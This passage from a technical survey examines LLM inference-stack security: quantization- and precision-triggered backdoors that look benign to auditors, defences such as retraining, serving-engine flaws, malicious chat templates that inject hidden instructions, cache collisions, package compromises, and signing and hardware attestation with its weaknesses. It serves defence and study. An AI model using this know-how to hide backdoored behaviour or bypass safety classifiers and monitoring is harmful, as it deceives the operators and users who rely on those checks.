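The second column gives the worst result for each method, averaged over three number formats. QuantGuard's 63.0% is an outlier, since its next-highest figure is 3.8%. The newer attack is more worrying because it defeated every older defence in the table that the researchers tested against it. This suggests that a defence that removes all known backdoors may have no effect on a new one.

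That warning applies to ReQOR too. Its designers ran the comparison and used fixed settings for the competing methods, although QVec normally searches for a suitable α for each model. They also didn't test an attacker who knows about ReQOR and keeps the differences small on harmless prompts. The version with 32 directions raises average memory use only from 2.81 to 2.90 gibibytes, while restoring all directions raises it to 4.90. Both versions require the full-precision original, so someone who has only a quantized file can't use either.

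### Changing the arithmetic

When a backdoor depends on rounding differences between stacks, an operator can try to shrink or disturb those differences. Loose and colleagues tested this on a model that began each answer with an invisible character showing which of two GPU types it was running on. Without a defence, the model produced the right character on both GPUs for every prompt. Running everything in 32-bit arithmetic, an approximation of LayerCast, reduced the share of prompts for which it did so to below 1%. Pruning, which set a tenth of the weights to zero, also reduced it to below 1%. Both defences changed benchmark scores by less than a point, but 32-bit arithmetic made the model much slower.

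These results cover one pair of GPUs and the harmless marker task, not the vulnerable code. The attack also wasn't designed to survive the defences, and Loose and colleagues warn that an attacker who planned for the defences might get around them.

The hardware experiments support that warning. When Möller and colleagues built a backdoor for 32-bit arithmetic, it worked reliably in that format. When they ran the same models in mixed precision, its success rate fell to between 10% and 25%. This suggests that an unexpected change of format can matter more than high precision. Other changes in the arithmetic did not reliably stop the backdoor. Varying the batch size stopped it on some combinations of model and GPU, but on others it still worked nearly every time.

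Wang and colleagues got a different result from higher precision. They tested three defences on seven models, using prompts that contained the secret token:

| Defence | Attacker's answer with optimisation on | Normal answer with optimisation off |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 89.1% |
| Noise in the input | 47.1% | 62% |
| Higher precision | 77.1% | 23.0% |
| Further training on trusted data | 0.6% | 99.6% |

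Without a defence, the models looked normal in the unoptimised mode that an auditor would use. Higher precision made the optimised and unoptimised modes behave alike, but mostly by making both harmful. An auditor would then see the attacker's answer about 77% of the time on prompts that contain the secret token, but not on other prompts. An operator who raised the precision without testing for the token would still serve a harmful model.

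Input noise had inconsistent effects. It cut the success rate from 92% to 25% on Llama 3.2 3B but only from 79% to 78% on Qwen2.5 1.5B. It also lowered Mistral 7B's accuracy on ordinary prompts from 100% to 83%.

Every task in this study had only two possible answers, which makes the success rates look more dramatic than they are. On two of the tasks, the unmodified models gave the attacker's answer to 37% of the prompts on average with optimisation on. The difference between results with optimisation on and off is better evidence of a backdoor than the success rate alone.

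### Further training

Further training on trusted data was the only defence in that comparison that worked on every model. Attack success fell to at most 2%, and accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at 100%. Möller and colleagues also found that further training worked on image classifiers, where one step on clean data left the backdoor working in at most 6% of cases, and three steps in at most 0.6%. They recommend changing the model before deployment instead of relying on ordinary variation in the stack to break the attack.

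Training the model as advised changes its weights, so earlier safety results no longer apply and the publisher's hash no longer matches. Even harmless training data can weaken refusals, as the tests of QLoRA showed, so the operator has to test the trained model again.

Training can also activate a backdoor. Loose and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Gloaguen and colleagues on models that begin to misbehave only after a user fine-tunes them. According to Seo and colleagues, a 2025 attack called Q-Misalign produces unsafe behaviour that appears after quantization and persists through further training. So although training worked against Wang and colleagues' backdoor, it may not work against other kinds.

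### When the attacker guesses the wrong stack

An attacker who publishes weights usually doesn't know exactly how the victim will run them. Dardini and colleagues built their translation attacks for an 8-bit format and then tried other formats:

| Format used by the victim | NLLB, terms swapped | M2M100, terms swapped |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, as the attacker expected | 84.0% | 86.4% |
| NF4, 4-bit | 46.3% | 5.5% |
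| INT4, 4-bit | 5.1% | about 6% |

Switching to an unexpected format can therefore weaken an attack, but the effect depends on the model and the attacker's skill. A variation of the attack raised NLLB's figure in NF4 from 46% to 72%. Egashira and colleagues' GGUF attack avoids some of this uncertainty because one set of weights can target all nine formats at once.

The behaviour also transferred only partially between engines. When Wang and colleagues moved their models from PyTorch's compiler to vLLM, average success fell from 85.1% to 55.3%. Success was at least 50% in 17 of 28 combinations of model and task, but Llama 3.2 3B largely lost the behaviour. Loose and colleagues used a batch size of one, so their results don't show whether the platform backdoor would survive the changing batches of a busy service.

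The language models in these experiments had at most about 9 billion parameters, and most tasks were narrow, such as choosing between two answers or inserting a fixed phrase. Dardini and colleagues ran each experiment only once, on models with about a billion parameters. Their models lost quality at full precision, which a strict acceptance test might have caught. Researchers built all of these models themselves, so the experiments show that such attacks are possible but not whether anyone has used them against real users.

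## Security holes and compromised packages in serving software

The attacks in the previous section need specially built weights, but an attacker who controls the serving process, the running program that loads the model and answers requests, can change the answers without modifying the weights file. In 2025 and 2026, researchers disclosed many flaws that could give an outsider this control, and criminals inserted malicious code into packages that AI software depends on. In the documented cases, the attackers stole credentials or computing time. No documented attack has used a flaw in an inference engine or a compromised package to change a deployed model's answers.

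### What control of the serving process allows

Whoever controls the serving process can change each step between the user's request and the answer:

| Part of the process | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|
| Prompt and chat template | add or remove instructions after the user has sent the request |
| Weights in GPU memory | replace them while the file on disk keeps its correct hash |
| Logits and sampling code | make chosen words more or less likely, including those that begin a refusal |
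| Safety filters | skip the separate check on prompts and answers, or mark everything as harmless |
| Logs | leave out the altered requests, or record the original text in their place |

Some of these changes are ordinary features. SGLang can load new weights into a running server, which is useful in reinforcement learning because training keeps updating the weights. SGLang also lets operators supply their own code for adjusting the logits.

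An attacker could limit the changes to one customer or to one request in a thousand, so a tester might see only normal answers. The same access exposes users' prompts, the operator's passwords and the weights.

### Unsafe deserialisation and copied code

The most serious flaws allow remote code execution, meaning an attacker can run programs on the server from another machine. Many come from the way an engine passes messages between its processes. An engine usually has several, such as one that schedules requests and others that drive the GPUs. To send a Python object, one process turns it into bytes, and the receiving process deserialises those bytes, which means it rebuilds the object from them.

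Many engines have used Python's pickle format for this. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, explains that a pickle contains both data and instructions for rebuilding the object. Python follows those instructions as it reads the message, so unpickling a message from an untrusted sender may run that sender's code. This does little harm if only the engine's own processes can send messages, but it is a critical flaw if the engine accepts messages from other machines without checking who sent them.

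Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* describes how this mistake spread. The company found it in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024 and then in vLLM, SGLang, Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server. Programmers had copied code between projects, sometimes line for line, and the vulnerable file in SGLang begins with the words "Adapted from vLLM".

The projects fixed the flaw in different ways. Meta and Modular switched to formats that hold only data, and Nvidia added a cryptographic check on each message. vLLM made its rewritten core the default, but DigiconAsia notes that the old core remained vulnerable.

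Oligo Security called SGLang's fixes incomplete, and later disclosures support that judgement. Version 0.5.10 fixed two deserialisation flaws that CERT/CC published in March 2026. In May, CERT/CC's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026) described two more. One was in the feature that lets operators adjust the logits. It is off by default, but according to Antiproof's *Three RCEs in SGLang*, SGLang's documentation recommends it for serving DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4.

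Another deserialisation flaw followed on 16 July. CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) reports that the maintainers had begun to replace pickle, but a setting still left it on by default. Two weeks later, CERT/CC published six more SGLang flaws. One let attackers bypass a filter for dangerous pickles because its list of forbidden operations was incomplete. Another let an outsider copy all the model's weights if the operator had not set an access key. No patches were available when CERT/CC published the May and July notes.

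Two other projects had flaws with the same cause that autumn. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-90919* (2026) lists a critical deserialisation flaw in the engine LightLLM. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reports that the flaw in LMCache, which stores key-value caches for engines such as vLLM, affected versions going back a year.

Most of these flaws are dangerous only if an operator turns on an optional feature and lets other machines reach it. LMCache's server accepts only local connections by default. But the project's example for running it on a cluster opens it to every network connection, and its official container images ran it with full administrator rights. Oligo Security found thousands of sockets of the affected kind open to the internet. Some clearly belonged to inference servers in production, though the company doesn't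 say how many.

### Model files and altered templates

Attackers can also use a model file to compromise the software that loads it. Many chat templates are small programs in a language called Jinja, and GGUF files include the template along with the weights. In April 2026, CERT/CC warned that SGLang ran these templates without a sandbox, a restricted environment that keeps a program from accessing the rest of the machine. An attacker could therefore take over the server through a malicious template when SGLang used it to rank documents. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-5760* (2026) gives the flaw a severity of 9.8 out of 10. CERT/CC got no response from the maintainers, but Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760* lists only versions before 0.5.11 as vulnerable.

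Other fields in model files cause similar problems. In one of SGLang's July flaws, the server fell back to pickle when it loaded certain older weight files. In 2024, Ollama fixed a flaw known as Probllama. Ollama had not checked a field that identifies each part of a downloaded model, so an attacker could use a malicious model to write files elsewhere on the machine and take it over.

A sandbox doesn't protect against a malicious template that only writes text, because writing text is a template's normal function. Templates can contain conditions, so one could add a hidden instruction to the prompt only when the user mentions a particular subject. In 2025 the security company Pillar Security warned that attackers could distribute such templates in GGUF files. It based the warning on a demonstration, not on an attack against real users.

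An attacker can alter a template without exploiting a flaw in the engine or changing the weights. But an altered template is easier to find than a backdoor in the weights, because a template is readable text. An operator can compare it line by line with the version the model's developer published, or replace it with that version. A mismatch doesn't prove tampering, because people who repackage models also change templates to fix the harmless errors described earlier.

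### Cache collisions

Prefix caching created a flaw that directly affects a model's answers. If two different 16-token blocks have the same hash, vLLM may reuse the keys and values of the wrong block, and the model then continues as if the prompt had contained someone else's text.

Such collisions almost never happen by chance. A fingerprint of 64 bits has 2⁶⁴ possible values. If a prompt has *m* blocks and the cache holds *N*, the probability of an accidental match is roughly

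$$P\approx\frac{m\,N}{2^{64}}$$

The vLLM advisory, which CIRCL's *GHSA-rm76-4mrf-v9r8* (2025) reproduces, assumes a cache of 50,000 messages and an average prompt length of 300. If that length is in tokens, each prompt has about 19 blocks and the cache holds about 950,000 blocks. The formula then gives one collision per trillion requests, which matches the advisory's estimate.

An attacker could cause a hash collision deliberately. vLLM used Python's built-in hash function, and MITRE's *CVE-2025-25183* explains that Python 3.12 made one of the function's inputs predictable. Someone who knew a service's prompts could look for different text with the same hash and put it in the cache first. If the targeted block belonged to a system prompt, the model might lose some of its instructions, although nobody has measured the effect on refusals.

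Version 0.7.2 fixed the problem in early 2025. OSV's *CVE-2025-25183* (2025) gives it a severity score of only 2.6, partly because an attack would be difficult. These scores are designed for software in general and barely reflect how much an altered answer matters, so a flaw with a low score could still be important for safety testing.

Red Hat's *CVE-2025-46722* describes a similar flaw in how vLLM handled images, which could let an attacker poison the cache and cause unexpected output. vLLM's fingerprint of an image covered its pixel values but not its width and height, so two images with the same pixels in different shapes could have the same fingerprint. vLLM fixed this in version 0.9.0.

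Operators can also give each customer a separate value, the cache salt, which vLLM mixes into the fingerprints so that customers don't share cached blocks. In setups that used LMCache, a malformed salt could crash the engine until vLLM fixed the flaw in September 2026. In October, a GitHub user alleged that outsiders could read different customers' cached data in LMCache. When The Hacker News reported the allegation, the maintainers had not confirmed it.

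### Severity, versions and fixes

Triton Inference Server, Nvidia's server for many types of AI model, had flaws that let attackers bypass its authentication. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24207* (2026) lists one bypass that could lead to code execution or data tampering, and MITRE's *CVE-2026-24206* records a second. Upgrading once was not enough, because in September 2026 the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-900)* (2026) reported further flaws in versions up to 26.06.

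The flaw in llama.cpp was a memory error in an optional component that spreads a model across several machines. The component skipped a size check for empty blocks of data and could then write to memory it should not touch (Faisal, 2026, *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers*).

vLLM's memory problem was less severe. Ferris (2026), in *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0*, describes how an outsider could exhaust a server's memory through its support for one family of image models. vLLM had already released version 0.30.0 by the time Ferris wrote about the flaw in October, so operators who kept up with releases already had the fix.

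The table below also includes a code-injection flaw in SGLang from OffSeq's *CVE-2026-111391* (2026) and the LMCache fix recorded in OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026). Scores of 9 and above are critical on the usual scale from 0 to 10.

| Software | Flaw | Published | Severity | Versions affected | Fixed in | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM | predictable cache fingerprints | February 2025 | 2.6 | before 0.7.2 | 0.7.2 | OSV |
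| vLLM | unsafe deserialisation | May 2025 | 8.0 | old core | new core | DigiconAsia |
| vLLM | crash from a malformed cache salt | 2026 | 6.5 | before 0.30.0, with LMCache | 0.30.0 | The Hacker News |
| vLLM | memory exhaustion | October 2026 | – | 0.10.2 to 0.24.x | 0.25.0 | Ferris |
| SGLang | unsafe deserialisation | March 2026 | – | before 0.5.10 | 0.5.10 | CERT/CC |
| SGLang | code in chat templates | April 2026 | 9.8 | before 0.5.11 | 0.5.11 | Wiz |
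| SGLang | two code-execution flaws, one file-writing flaw | May 2026 | 9.1 to 9.8 | from 0.4.1.post7 or 0.5.5 | no patch at publication | Antiproof |
| SGLang | six flaws, including theft of weights | July 2026 | – | – | no patch at publication | CERT/CC |
| SGLang | code injection | October 2026 | critical | 0.5.10 to 0.5.22 | – | OffSeq |
| Triton | authentication bypass | May 2026 | 9.8 | before r26.03 | r26.03 | Lutra Security |
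| llama.cpp | memory error | November 2026 | 9.8 | b11450 to b12657 | b12658 | Faisal |
| LMCache | unsafe deserialisation | October 2026 | 9.8 | 0.3.9 to 0.5.5 | 0.5.6 | OffSeq |

The number of entries doesn't show which engine is safest, because it partly reflects where researchers have looked. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that many vulnerability scanners expect ordinary version numbers and can misjudge llama.cpp's build numbers. It adds that a server with no authentication is at risk even if its software has no flaw, since an outsider can use its GPUs or tamper with its models. People often expose Ollama, among other programs, in this way.

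In August 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA said that attackers were exploiting a flaw in Ray, a framework for spreading machine-learning work across computers, which vLLM can use. According to SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026), a developer running Ray could trigger the attack just by visiting a malicious website. Ray's developers had disclosed the flaw nine months earlier, and version 2.52.0 fixes it.

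There is little public evidence that attackers have exploited flaws in the engines themselves. CISA's entry for the vLLM cache flaw listed its exploitation status as "none" in February 2025, and heise online's *AI Tools* found no sign of attacks on five Triton flaws from 2026. But the article also noted that administrators had no clear way to recognise a compromised machine, so the absence of reports is weak evidence that no attacks occurred.

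### Compromised packages

An attacker can also get into a server through a package that the operator installs voluntarily. An early case involved PyTorch in December 2022. Its nightly builds depended on a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch kept in its own index. Someone uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI, the main public index of Python packages, and the installer preferred the public copy. (This package belongs to the Triton programming language for GPU kernels, not to Nvidia's server.)

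Two years later, attackers compromised the release process of Ultralytics, a computer-vision library. PyPI analyzed the attack afterward. The most serious case for language models came in March 2026, when someone published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to many AI providers.

| Package | Date | Time available | What the malicious code did |
|---|---|---|---|
| torchtriton, used by PyTorch's nightly builds | December 2022 | about five days | stole system details, login keys and other files |
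| Ultralytics | December 2024 | about twelve hours for the first release | mined cryptocurrency |
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 24 March 2026 | 2 hours 32 minutes | stole credentials |
| telnyx 4.87.1 and 4.87.2, a communications library | 27 March 2026 | 3 hours 42 minutes | stole credentials |

Datadog Security Labs' *Litellm And Telnyx Compromised On Pypi* (2026) traces the LiteLLM attack to the compromise of Trivy five days earlier. LiteLLM's build system used Trivy to scan software for vulnerabilities, and the attackers apparently obtained the credentials for publishing LiteLLM packages from that system. They uploaded their versions straight to PyPI and left the public source code unchanged, so comparing the published package with the source code would have revealed the attack, but reading the source code alone would not.

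PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious LiteLLM versions. The first report came after 1 hour 19 minutes, and PyPI blocked the package 1 hour 12 minutes later. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the packages were available for only about 40 minutes. PyPI's figure is more reliable because PyPI runs the index and records the uploads. LiteLLM itself advised anyone who had installed the package during a window of more than five hours to check their systems.

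According to Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys*, people noticed the malware because a bug made it keep starting new processes until a machine crashed. Without that bug, it could have collected passwords for much longer.

Pinning exact versions protected some users. LiteLLM's official container image was unaffected because it used a fixed list of packages. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations took the newest version. PyPI recommends that developers pin both the version and the hash of each package, and wait a few days before installing new releases.

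Waiting three days before installing a new release would have avoided the malicious versions of LiteLLM and telnyx, but would not have protected against the last two days of the PyTorch attack. It also delays urgent security fixes unless the operator makes an exception for them. Waiting works only if someone else installs the package first and notices the problem. Signatures and build records, the subject of the next section, can help show whether a release came from the project's usual build process.

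### Theft and changed answers

Most of the documented attacks stole data or mined cryptocurrency. The malicious code in torchtriton, LiteLLM and telnyx stole data, while the code in Ultralytics used other people's computers for mining. Oligo Security mentions an earlier campaign, ShadowRay, that also installed mining software on GPU servers. SC Media doesn't say what attackers did once they got in through the Ray flaw that CISA reported in 2026.

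The malicious code in LiteLLM could have rewritten prompts and replies, because both pass through the gateway. LiteLLM's developers found that the code searched for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, and they reported no changes to prompts or replies. PyPI warns that criminals use stolen credentials to compromise more packages, and stolen cloud credentials could also give attackers access to the machines that serve a model.

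Two incidents outside the inference engine came closer to changing what a model does. In May 2025, xAI said that someone had altered the system prompt of its chatbot Grok on X without authorisation. This made Grok bring up a political topic in unrelated replies, but xAI described it as a breach of its internal policies, not as an attack through a software flaw. Two months later, someone inserted into a release of Amazon's Q coding assistant instructions to delete users' files. Amazon said an error in the added code kept it from working.

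One reason for the lack of documented cases may be that credentials and computing time are easier to sell than altered answers. Altered answers are also harder to notice. The LiteLLM malware crashed a machine and sent stolen data to an unfamiliar address, but an attacker who changed a few replies inside the serving process would not need to do either.

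## Signing, reproducible builds and hardware attestation

An operator who installs an inference engine can't tell from the files alone whether its developers released them. A signature shows that a file hasn't changed since its publisher signed it, a build record connects a program to its source code, and hardware attestation shows which program a server started. Together they can show that the deployed software is the approved software, but not that it works correctly.

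### Signing a model

A publisher signs a model with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The check fails if even one bit of a signed file changes.

A model usually consists of many files, so the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) created a format that covers them all. According to Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, the signing tool computes a hash of each file, lists the hashes in a manifest *M*, and signs the manifest:

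$$M=\big\{(\text{name}_i,\;H(\text{file}_i))\big\}_{i=1}^{n},\qquad \sigma=\operatorname{Sign}_{\text{private key}}(M)$$

One signature can cover the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer. It is in a separate file, so the publisher doesn't have to repackage the model.

A valid signature shows only that the holder of some key signed the files, so the user also has to know whose key it is. Publishers can sign with a certificate, a bare key or Sigstore, a service that ties a signature to an online identity. In the example in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the user specifies the identity they expect and the provider that vouches for it. If a user accepts any valid signature, an attacker can alter a model, sign it with their own account and pass the check.

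Signing matters for models because, as OpenSSF points out, the team that trains a foundation model is usually not the team that deploys it. But the original signature doesn't cover a quantized copy, because quantization creates new files. Whoever made the copy has to sign it, and users then have to trust that person too.

### Bills of materials and build records

A software bill of materials lists a program's components and their versions. When someone discloses a flaw in LMCache, for example, an operator can search the list to see whether any server runs an affected version. The two common formats are CycloneDX and SPDX. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif objects that both formats record a model's history without any cryptographic check. A list can therefore be incomplete or wrong without the format revealing it.

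One remedy is to sign the list as well. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, approved guidance on this in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025). OpenSSF is working with the coalition to extend its own signature format with details such as training data sources and the hardware used.

Build provenance records how someone turned source code into a finished package. SLSA, a widely used framework for this, has four levels. SLSA's *Build* specification defines them as follows:

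| Level | Requirement | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | none | nothing |
| L1 | a record of who built the package, how, and from what source; it may be unsigned | mistakes, such as building from the wrong version of the source |
| L2 | a hosted build platform creates and signs the record | changes to the package after the build |
| L3 | the platform also separates builds from each other and keeps the signing key out of their reach | tampering during the build |

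The malicious LiteLLM packages show the difference between levels 2 and 3. The attackers uploaded them straight to PyPI, so an installer that required a signed record from LiteLLM's usual build platform would probably have rejected them. But the attackers apparently got their credentials from the build system, and at level 2 similar access might have let them forge the record. Level 3 would have made forgery much harder, though at either level the record helps only if the installer checks it.

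Such a record doesn't show that the source code is harmless. If a developer merges a bug or a malicious change, a level 3 platform will build it as written. Version 1.2 of SLSA therefore brought back a separate track for source code.

### Reproducible builds

Even a signed build record requires trust in the build platform. A reproducible build reduces that trust, because anyone can compile the same source and check that they get an identical program. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs, explains how this works when the parties don't trust each other. One party builds and publishes the program, the others build it too, and everyone compares the results.

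Each step of a build has to be reproducible, because a difference at any step changes the final hash. Often a compiler produces the program, a second tool puts it in a container, and a third packages the container for protected hardware. Many builds fail to reproduce for harmless reasons, such as a timestamp or a dependency without a fixed version, like FlashInfer in vLLM's earlier builds.

If a build isn't reproducible, experts can use binary analysis tools to compare the program with its source, or the parties can rely on a program that a third party has already checked. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the build tools also need checking. They cite a 2016 talk about a build environment that downloaded its tools over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have replaced them. If everyone uses the same compromised compiler, their builds will match even though they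 are all compromised.

Reproducibility here concerns the program, not its output, which can still vary with the batch.

### How a server reports what it is running

All these checks apply to files, and an operator could check one program and run another. Hardware attestation addresses this by having a chip measure the software as the server starts. Each component is hashed together with the result of the previous step:

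$$m_k=H\big(m_{k-1}\,\|\,H(c_k)\big)$$

Here *c*ₖ is the *k*-th component to load, *m*ₖ is the measurement after that step, and the double bar joins two strings. Suppose a server loads its firmware, then an operating system, then an inference engine. Changing one byte of the operating system changes the second measurement and therefore the third, even if the engine is the same. The chip signs the final value with a key that software can't read, and a remote user compares it with the value they expect.

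Attestation usually comes with a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a machine with its own encrypted memory. The machine's ordinary operating system can't read that memory, and debugging tools don't work inside the environment. Engineers call the combination of attestation and a trusted execution environment confidential computing. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP apply it to whole virtual machines.

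*Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research group, describes a chat system that uses hardware attestation. Before sending any text, the user's computer requests signed reports from the server's processor and its Nvidia H100 GPU. It checks that both chips are genuine and in confidential mode, and that the virtual machine's measurement matches a value the researchers published. It then encrypts the prompt so that only the protected environment can read it.

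### Releasing keys only to approved software

A signed report has no effect if nobody checks it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a way to make the check unavoidable:

1. The model's owner encrypts the weights and keeps the decryption key on a separate key server.
2. The protected program starts on the inference machine and sends the key server a signed report, which contains the program's measurement and a temporary public key.
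3. The key server checks the signature and compares the measurement with its list of approved programs.
4. If they match, the key server encrypts the decryption key with the temporary public key, so that only that program can use it.

A program that isn't on the approved list can't load the weights. A developer could use this for safety by approving only the software versions that have passed its tests, although the published designs are mainly meant to protect users' data and prevent theft of the weights.

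The scheme's security depends on who controls the list. If a cloud company hosts the key server, someone who takes over an administrator's account could approve their own program by editing one policy. The owner can run the key server on its own machine or inside the protected environment, but both are harder to build. The owner also has to remove old versions from the list. Otherwise an attacker can start a version with a known flaw, and its attestation report will still be valid.

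### Including the GPU

A language model runs mostly on GPUs, so protecting the main processor isn't enough. Some GPUs, including the H100, have their own protected mode, which turns off debugging features and performance counters. The main processor encrypts the data before sending it, and the GPU decrypts it into private memory. An operator can also attach an ordinary accelerator to a protected virtual machine, but the data then travels between them unencrypted.

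Hardware attestation is harder for large models. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that these models don't fit in one protected environment and that support for these environments varies between types of accelerator. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat the accelerator as a single device and leave out of scope the links between accelerators, which a large model depends on. Jin and colleagues run the main computation outside protected hardware and recheck randomly chosen parts of it inside.

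The alternative is a zero-knowledge proof, which proves mathematically, without revealing the weights, that a particular model produced an answer. Jin and colleagues cite a system that needs up to 15 minutes of extra work for one token from a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, a 200-token answer would take about two days. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also puts the slowdown at several orders of magnitude.

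Hardware attestation adds much less overhead because it doesn't require a proof for each token. Its main overhead comes from encrypting data on its way to and from memory and the GPU. In their announcements of confidential inference, Apple, Google and Anthropic give no figures for how much this encryption slows a large model in production.

### One deployment from weights to settings

Suppose an operator downloads a signed model and serves it with vLLM on rented GPUs. Each part of the stack has its own evidence, and each has a common way of escaping it:

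| Part | Evidence | How the chain commonly breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, tokenizer and chat template | the publisher's signature | the operator quantizes the model or edits the template |
| Container with the engine | build record and hash of the container | the container downloads more code when it starts |
| Driver and GPU firmware | versions and measurements in the attestation reports | the machine's owner updates the driver separately |
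| Kernels compiled on the server | indirect, through the compiler and source code | the machine code doesn't exist when the developers sign the container |
| Settings | a hash, if the operator includes them in the measured files | someone changes an option or a feature flag later |

Kernels are the hardest part to cover. Tools such as torch.compile write GPU code when the server first runs a model or meets a new input shape, and Nvidia's driver may translate that code again before the GPU runs it. If the measurement fixes the source, the compiler, the driver and the GPU type, one can argue that the compiled code should be as expected. But some tools time several versions of a kernel on the machine and keep the fastest, so two servers with the same measurement can run different kernels. Engines often save compiled kernels to disk for reuse, and anyone who can write to that folder may be able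 to replace them.

An operator can close much of this gap by compiling the kernels during the build, shipping them in the signed container and turning off compilation on the server. This requires a separate build for each type of GPU and a general-purpose kernel for any shape that the builders didn't foresee.

Settings are easier to measure but also easier to change. A measurement taken at startup doesn't cover later changes, such as SGLang loading new weights into a running server. Users can also set the temperature and other options with every request, so signing the container can't guarantee which values are used.

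*EigenAI* (Ribeiro Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that records enough about each request for other people to recompute the answer. Each request specifies the model, the container's hash, the GPU type, the driver and toolkit versions, the decoding policy and the random seed. The operator then signs a receipt with hashes of the request and the output. Few services need all of this for every answer, but an evaluator could attach the same list to a safety test, and anyone could then check whether the deployed stack still matches it.

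### Anthropic's trusted loader

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes a design that reduces how much software one has to trust. Most of the inference server stays outside the protected environment, where engineers can change it often. A small program called the loader runs in a separate virtual machine. Only the loader decrypts the weights and prompts, passes them to the accelerator and returns encrypted results.

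The loader runs only programs signed by Anthropic's build server, which requires several engineers to have reviewed the code. This rule could also cover the kernels in the table above, so that the accelerator would not run machine code compiled or replaced on the inference server.

Anthropic designed the system to keep data secret even if the rest of the inference server is faulty or hostile. Safety testing needs a stronger guarantee, because software outside the loader can still affect the answers. The API server, a separate machine, turns the prompt into tokens, so a template error there wouldn't change the loader's measurement. The routing fault of August 2025 could also have occurred between servers that all passed attestation.

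Anthropic mentions that the loader could be extended to run the model only on requests signed by a safety classifier. An attacker who controlled the rest of the server then couldn't skip the classifier, although the classifier could still make mistakes. Anthropic calls the project early research and doesn't commit to offering it as a product. It also says the technology for sharing encrypted memory with an accelerator isn't well established, so for now it would rely on its cloud providers for physical security.

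### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple has gone further in letting outsiders check its software. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, published in 2024, introduced a service for AI requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. Apple promised to publish the software image of every production build and to list its measurement in a public log. In a passage quoted by 9to5Mac, the company says that users' devices will send data only to servers that can attest to running publicly listed software. The user's device therefore does the checking, and the check would fail if Apple quietly switched one group of users to an unlisted version.

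Private Cloud Compute originally ran only on Apple's own chips. In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that it would also run on Google Cloud, using Nvidia GPUs and Intel processors with TDX. Apple keeps control of the software and promises to publish all the binaries for the Google Cloud machines too. It also keeps a permanent record of every machine in the service, to make it harder for someone to slip in altered hardware. For components that could leak user data, at least two chips from independent vendors must attest to the software.

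*Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) gives Google's account of the project. It uses Nvidia Blackwell GPUs, Google's Titan chip checks the startup process, and the two companies wrote an open-source version of the software that runs underneath the virtual machines. Apple said the full set of protections would arrive gradually during a summer preview.

For safety testing, the main benefit is that outsiders can see when the software changes. An evaluator can use a new log entry as a signal to test again, though the entry doesn't show whether the model now refuses more or less. This would work best if the log also covered the model weights, which Apple didn't mention in its announcement of the expansion.

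### Correct reports about faulty software

Attestation shows which software is running, but not whether that software is correct or safe. Anthropic's own engineers wrote and deployed the sampling code that dropped Claude's most likely token in 2025, so that code would have had a valid signature, a complete build record and a correct attestation report. The same is true of the Kimi K2 template that lost its generation prompt in vLLM, and of weights that a malicious publisher builds to misbehave after quantization and then signs under their own name.

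These practices still help with such faults. If an operator can prove which version was running at a given time, engineers can find the affected requests and reproduce the error. An operator can also reject anything that differs from the version it tested, which would stop accidental changes as well as malicious ones.

A user can receive an accurate attestation report and still be connected to a different server. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (July 2026) described research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden on attested TLS, a protocol that combines attestation with an encrypted connection. An attacker could show a user a genuine server's valid report while sending the user's data to a compromised machine. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The flaw affected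 Meta's Private Processing, which handles AI requests for WhatsApp. A standards group is adding formal verification, a mathematical check of the protocol's design, to its work on a new standard.

### Attacks on trusted hardware

Attestation also depends on the chip that signs the report. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack that requires physical access to a server. They extracted secret signing keys from Intel and AMD systems, some of them fully updated (The Hacker News, 2025). An attacker with such a key can forge reports. According to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*, the attack also broke attestation for Nvidia's GPUs, because that attestation relies on a protected virtual machine on the main processor. An operator could then run a model without any protection and still pass the check.

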